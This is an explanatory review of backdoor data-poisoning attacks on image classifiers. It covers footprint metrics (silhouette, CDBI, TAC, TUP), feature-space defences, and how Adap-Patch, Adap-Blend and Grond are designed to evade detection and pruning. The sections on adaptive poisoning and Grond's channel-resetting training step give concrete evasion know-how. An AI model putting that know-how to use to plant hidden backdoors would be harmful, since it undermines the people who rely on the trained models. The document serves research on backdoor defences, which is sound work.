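### How the study measures footprints

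Tajalli and colleagues measure the difference between a clean image and its triggered version with ten metrics, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

For the features, one of their measures is the silhouette score. Let *a* be an image's average distance to the other images in its own group, clean or poisoned, and *b* its average distance to the images in the other group. The score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

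averaged over all images. It is near 1 when the groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. A second measure compares the distributions of clean and triggered features.

The silhouette score can mislead when poisoned images split up by their original class, as WaNet's do. Warped trucks and warped frogs may each lie close to the clean airplanes, yet the poisoned images as a whole look scattered. Tajalli and colleagues therefore added a measure that compares each original class *p* separately with the clean images of the target class *t*:

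$$\text{CDBI} = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \frac{S_t + S_p}{M_{t,p}}$$

*S* is a group's spread around its centre and *M* is the distance between the two centres, so a high value means overlap.

For the weights, the trigger-activated change (TAC) of a channel is the average change in its output when the trigger is added. UCLC is an upper limit on how strongly a channel can react to any change in its input, which one can calculate from the weights alone. A channel might react to the trigger without influencing the prediction, or influence the prediction without reacting to the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues' second new measure, TUP, is high only when a channel does both:

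$$\text{TUP} = \frac{\text{TAC in the backdoored model}}{\text{TAC in a clean model}} \times \text{UCLC}$$

### No attack has a small footprint everywhere

To combine measures with different units, they ranked the models on each dataset and averaged the ranks. In this table 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest:

| Attack | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
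| Blended pattern | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. No attack or family of attacks has among the smallest footprints in all three. Grond comes closest, but its image footprint is only slightly below the middle.

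Tajalli and colleagues also checked whether one measure can replace another, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures order the models identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Measures within the same space were moderately correlated (0.69 for the image, 0.61 for features and 0.50 for weights). Image measures had almost no correlation with feature measures (−0.09) and a slight negative correlation with weight measures (−0.28).

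That last figure is thin evidence for their claim that making a trigger fainter can concentrate the backdoor in fewer channels. When they pooled the datasets and accounted for all 76 models coming from only ten attacks, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero (no relation). The broader finding, that measures agree better within a space than across spaces, still held.

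The image column does not measure how easily people notice a trigger. A patch scores 0.37 and a warp 0.31, although people in Nguyen and Tran's test spotted patches far more easily than warps. The column also does not cover every statistical check. BppAttack has the smallest image footprint, but a program could expose it by counting colour levels.

### Why a failed attack can look stealthy

If an attacker poisons too few images, the network never learns the trigger. It still classifies a frog image with the trigger as a frog, the image's features stay among those of other frogs, and no channel reacts unusually. The attack scores excellently on every stealth measurement inside the model because there is no backdoor to detect.

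BppAttack on Imagenette shows how large this effect can be. When the poisoning rate fell from 5% to 0.3%, its ASR fell from 73.6% to 1.0% and its TAC from 59.2 to 0.39. Judged by TAC alone, the backdoor at 0.3% would seem to be one of the stealthiest in the study.

Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the 15 models whose ASR was below 60%, and again without the 25 below 80%. The same three attacks had the smallest footprints each time. The stricter filter left only one Adap-Patch model and one Grond model, so they trained each another 14 times. On two of the three feature-space measures, Adap-Patch always had a smaller footprint than 28 models with patch, blended, WaNet and BppAttack triggers. Grond always had a smaller footprint than those 28 models on two of the three weight-space measures.

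### Why the study is not a ranking

Unlike a BadNets attacker, Grond's attacker can adjust the weights during training, so Grond's smaller trace in the weights is weak evidence about which trigger is better.

The scores also depend on choices that other researchers might make differently. On CIFAR-10, Narcissus has a PSNR of 24.2 decibels for its training images but 14.9 for its amplified test images. By TAC, DFBA is far more conspicuous than a patch on CIFAR-10 (413 against 3.9), yet its TUP is lower than the patch's. TUP averages over the channels of one layer, which dilutes the signal from a backdoor that uses a single channel.

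For some measures, a smaller value may not be better for the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the clean model has a UCLC of 6.1, while the two Grond models have 3.6 and 3.2. A defender who knew the usual range for honest models might find such low values suspicious.

### Finding poisoned images by their features

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, the two methods for finding poisoned training images that did poorly against objects worn as triggers, date from 2018. Both train a network on the suspect data, then record the features φ(*x*) of every image with a given label, such as "airplane". If the attacker has labelled patched trucks and frogs as airplanes, the network recognises the real airplanes by their shape and the others by the patch, so the features tend to form two groups.

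Activation clustering compresses the features to a few numbers and splits the images into two clusters. If one cluster looks like a separate population, the defender removes it.

Spectral signatures gives each image a score. With μ as the average of the features and *v* as the direction in which they vary most, the score is

$$s_i = \big((\phi(x_i) - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and the defender discards the images with the highest scores. Suppose the label has 5,000 airplanes and 150 poisoned images, and the centres of the two groups are 10 units apart. The average lies about 0.3 units from the airplanes and 9.7 from the poisoned images, so typical scores are about 0.1 and 94, before adding the ordinary variation within each group. If the poisoned images are the majority, as they were in Wenger and colleagues' tests, the average lies closer to them and the clean photographs tend to get the higher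 scores.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested these methods on CIFAR-10. For each attack, 150 triggered images carried the target label. SPECTRE is a later refinement of spectral signatures that uses more robust statistics. The last three columns show the share of those 150 images that each defence removed:

| Attack | ASR without defence | Silhouette score | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
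|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.9% | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 89.0% | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Input-Aware | 97.5% | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% |
| Label-consistent | 93.6% | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

The plain blended pattern from 2017 was harder to separate from clean images than ISSBA or the Input-Aware trigger, two later triggers that vary from image to image. Activation clustering failed to detect it at all, although the attack was not designed to avoid detection in feature space.

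### Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why features separate. The network learns an exaggerated response to the trigger so that it outweighs everything else in the picture, and nothing in training requires the network to use the rest of the picture. They try to remove both causes with two attacks that need access only to the data.

The attacker adds the trigger to two groups of images, giving the first group the target label and leaving the second group's correct labels unchanged. A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify the second group. To fit both groups, the network has to use the image's content as well as the trigger, so its features for poisoned images combine the two.

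These correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker uses a fainter, incomplete trigger in training and the full one at test time. Adap-Blend cuts its pattern into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each training image. Adap-Patch adds one of four faint patches to each training image and uses two opaque patches together at test time. Varying the trigger also makes the poisoned images less likely to form a tight cluster.

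Qi and colleagues removed each ingredient from Adap-Blend in turn and ran SPECTRE:

| Version | ASR | Poisoned images removed | ASR after retraining on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| No correctly labelled triggered images | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Same full trigger in training and testing | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

This concealment requires the attacker to alter more images. Adap-Patch keeps the correct label on two thirds of its triggered images, so an attack that uses 150 images with the target label also needs 300 with their correct labels. Together, these 450 images make up 0.9% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the falsely labelled ones alone make up 0.3%.

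Poisoning more images doesn't necessarily help. Qi and colleagues found that the concealment failed as the number of falsely labelled images approached 1,000, because the network then learned a strong response to the trigger. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests, more poison also lowered Adap-Patch's ASR on CIFAR-10, from 92.2% to 30.1%, perhaps because the additional correctly labelled images taught the network to ignore the trigger. On the other three datasets, its ASR never exceeded 67% at either rate, so its success on CIFAR-10 with few poisoned images seems to be a special case.

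### Grond: limiting the trace in the weights

Defenders can also repair a model by pruning suspicious channels or fine-tuning it on clean images. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 earlier attacks against nine such repairs and found that every attack failed against at least one. They then designed a new attack, Grond, to resist these repairs.

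Grond's trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels. The attacker calculates it on a separately trained network and adds it to correctly labelled images of the target class. Because the pattern already pushes images towards that class, the attacked network has to change less to learn it.

The attacker also controls the training. After every pass through the data, the program calculates σ, a version of UCLC, for each channel *k*. Where σ is far above the layer's average, it replaces the channel's weights θ with the average weights of the layer:

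$$\theta_k \leftarrow \text{mean}(\theta) \quad \text{if } \sigma_k > \text{mean}(\sigma) + u \cdot \text{std}(\sigma)$$

The constant *u* sets the threshold. This step closely resembles what a pruning defence would do to the finished model, but the attacker applies it throughout training to keep the backdoor from concentrating in a few channels.

These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned:

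| Attack | Average ASR after four kinds of pruning | Average ASR after five kinds of fine-tuning | Lowest ASR after any of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| BppAttack | 7.4% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Input-Aware | 0.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| BadNets patch | 33.9% | 29.8% | 1.1% |
| Blended pattern | 39.7% | 62.0% | 0.3% |
| Adap-Blend | 66.1% | 33.3% | 1.2% |
| Narcissus | 84.5% | 64.2% | 24.0% |
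| Grond | 91.7% | 93.4% | 80.1% |

The two faintest triggers, WaNet and BppAttack, were among the easiest to remove. Xu, Liu and colleagues suspect that the network has to amplify a small change to the picture more strongly, which makes the responsible channels stand out.

Grond did less well on Imagenette, where its attack success rate reached 60.2% in Tajalli and colleagues' tests even with half of the target class poisoned. Their later study shares two authors, Xu and Picek, with the Grond paper, so it isn't an independent check of Grond.

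### How researchers test defences

Whether a trigger counts as stealthy often depends on which defences it evaded, so the quality of the defence tests matters. *The Last Line of Defense*, a November 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences.

More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. BadNets and blending were the most common attacks, and the five most common all dated from 2021 or earlier. Few papers used faint triggers or poisoned images with correct labels. Only 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence and prepares for it, and just nine of the 183 papers reported measuring the attack's stealth.

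Abad and colleagues then ran 15 of the defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using four network architectures and five attacks. Neural attention distillation did well on CIFAR-100, where it kept clean accuracy above 60% and cut average ASR to between 20% and 33%, depending on the poisoning rate. On ImageNet, however, it reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing. Meta-Sift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, cut ASR to below 1% on ImageNet with clean accuracy at about 71%, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 12%.

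They used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made some defences look worse than they are. Some attacks were also weak to begin with. Narcissus had an ASR below 2% on ImageNet without any defence, so a low ASR after a defence would not be evidence that the defence worked.

### What the attacker trades for what

The fairest comparison in Tajalli and colleagues' data is among the five data-only attacks, since they share one protocol and one kind of access. On Imagenette with 0.3% of the data poisoned, attack success was 86.7% for the patch, 73.5% for the blended pattern, 54.4% for Adap-Blend, 13.6% for Narcissus and 0.6% for Adap-Patch. The two attacks that use false labels and don't try to hide in the features were the most successful. When an attacker can slip in only a few images, each additional form of concealment seems to reduce attack success substantially.

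An attacker who runs the training has little reason to keep the poisoning rate low, because the customer never sees the images. BppAttack's failure at 0.3% therefore matters less than it first appears. At 5% on CIFAR-10, BppAttack had the smallest image footprint and an ASR of 99.8%, so its faint trigger reduced its success by almost nothing. Small footprints inside the model, however, came with lower success. The Adap-Patch model with the smallest feature footprint of all 76 models had an ASR of 41.6%.

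Triggers that vary between images also tend to require more access. Dunnett and colleagues sorted nine well-known attacks by trigger type and required access. All four with a fixed trigger need access only to the data, while four of the five with a varying trigger need control of the training. Such control is plausible, since 48.1% of participants in an industry survey they cite used weights from third parties.

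Comparisons across papers are much weaker evidence. In the survey, a blended pattern had an average ASR of 51.2% on undefended ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-100, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. Tajalli and colleagues measured 88.6% for the same kind of trigger, dataset and network at a poisoning rate of only 0.3%. Results for Narcissus on CIFAR-10 conflict even more. Earlier papers reported 97.4% and 50.1%, and Tajalli and colleagues measured 98.9% with 150 poisoned images. A gap of ten or twenty points between two triggers from different papers could easily come from differences in training settings or in the strength of the trigger at test time.
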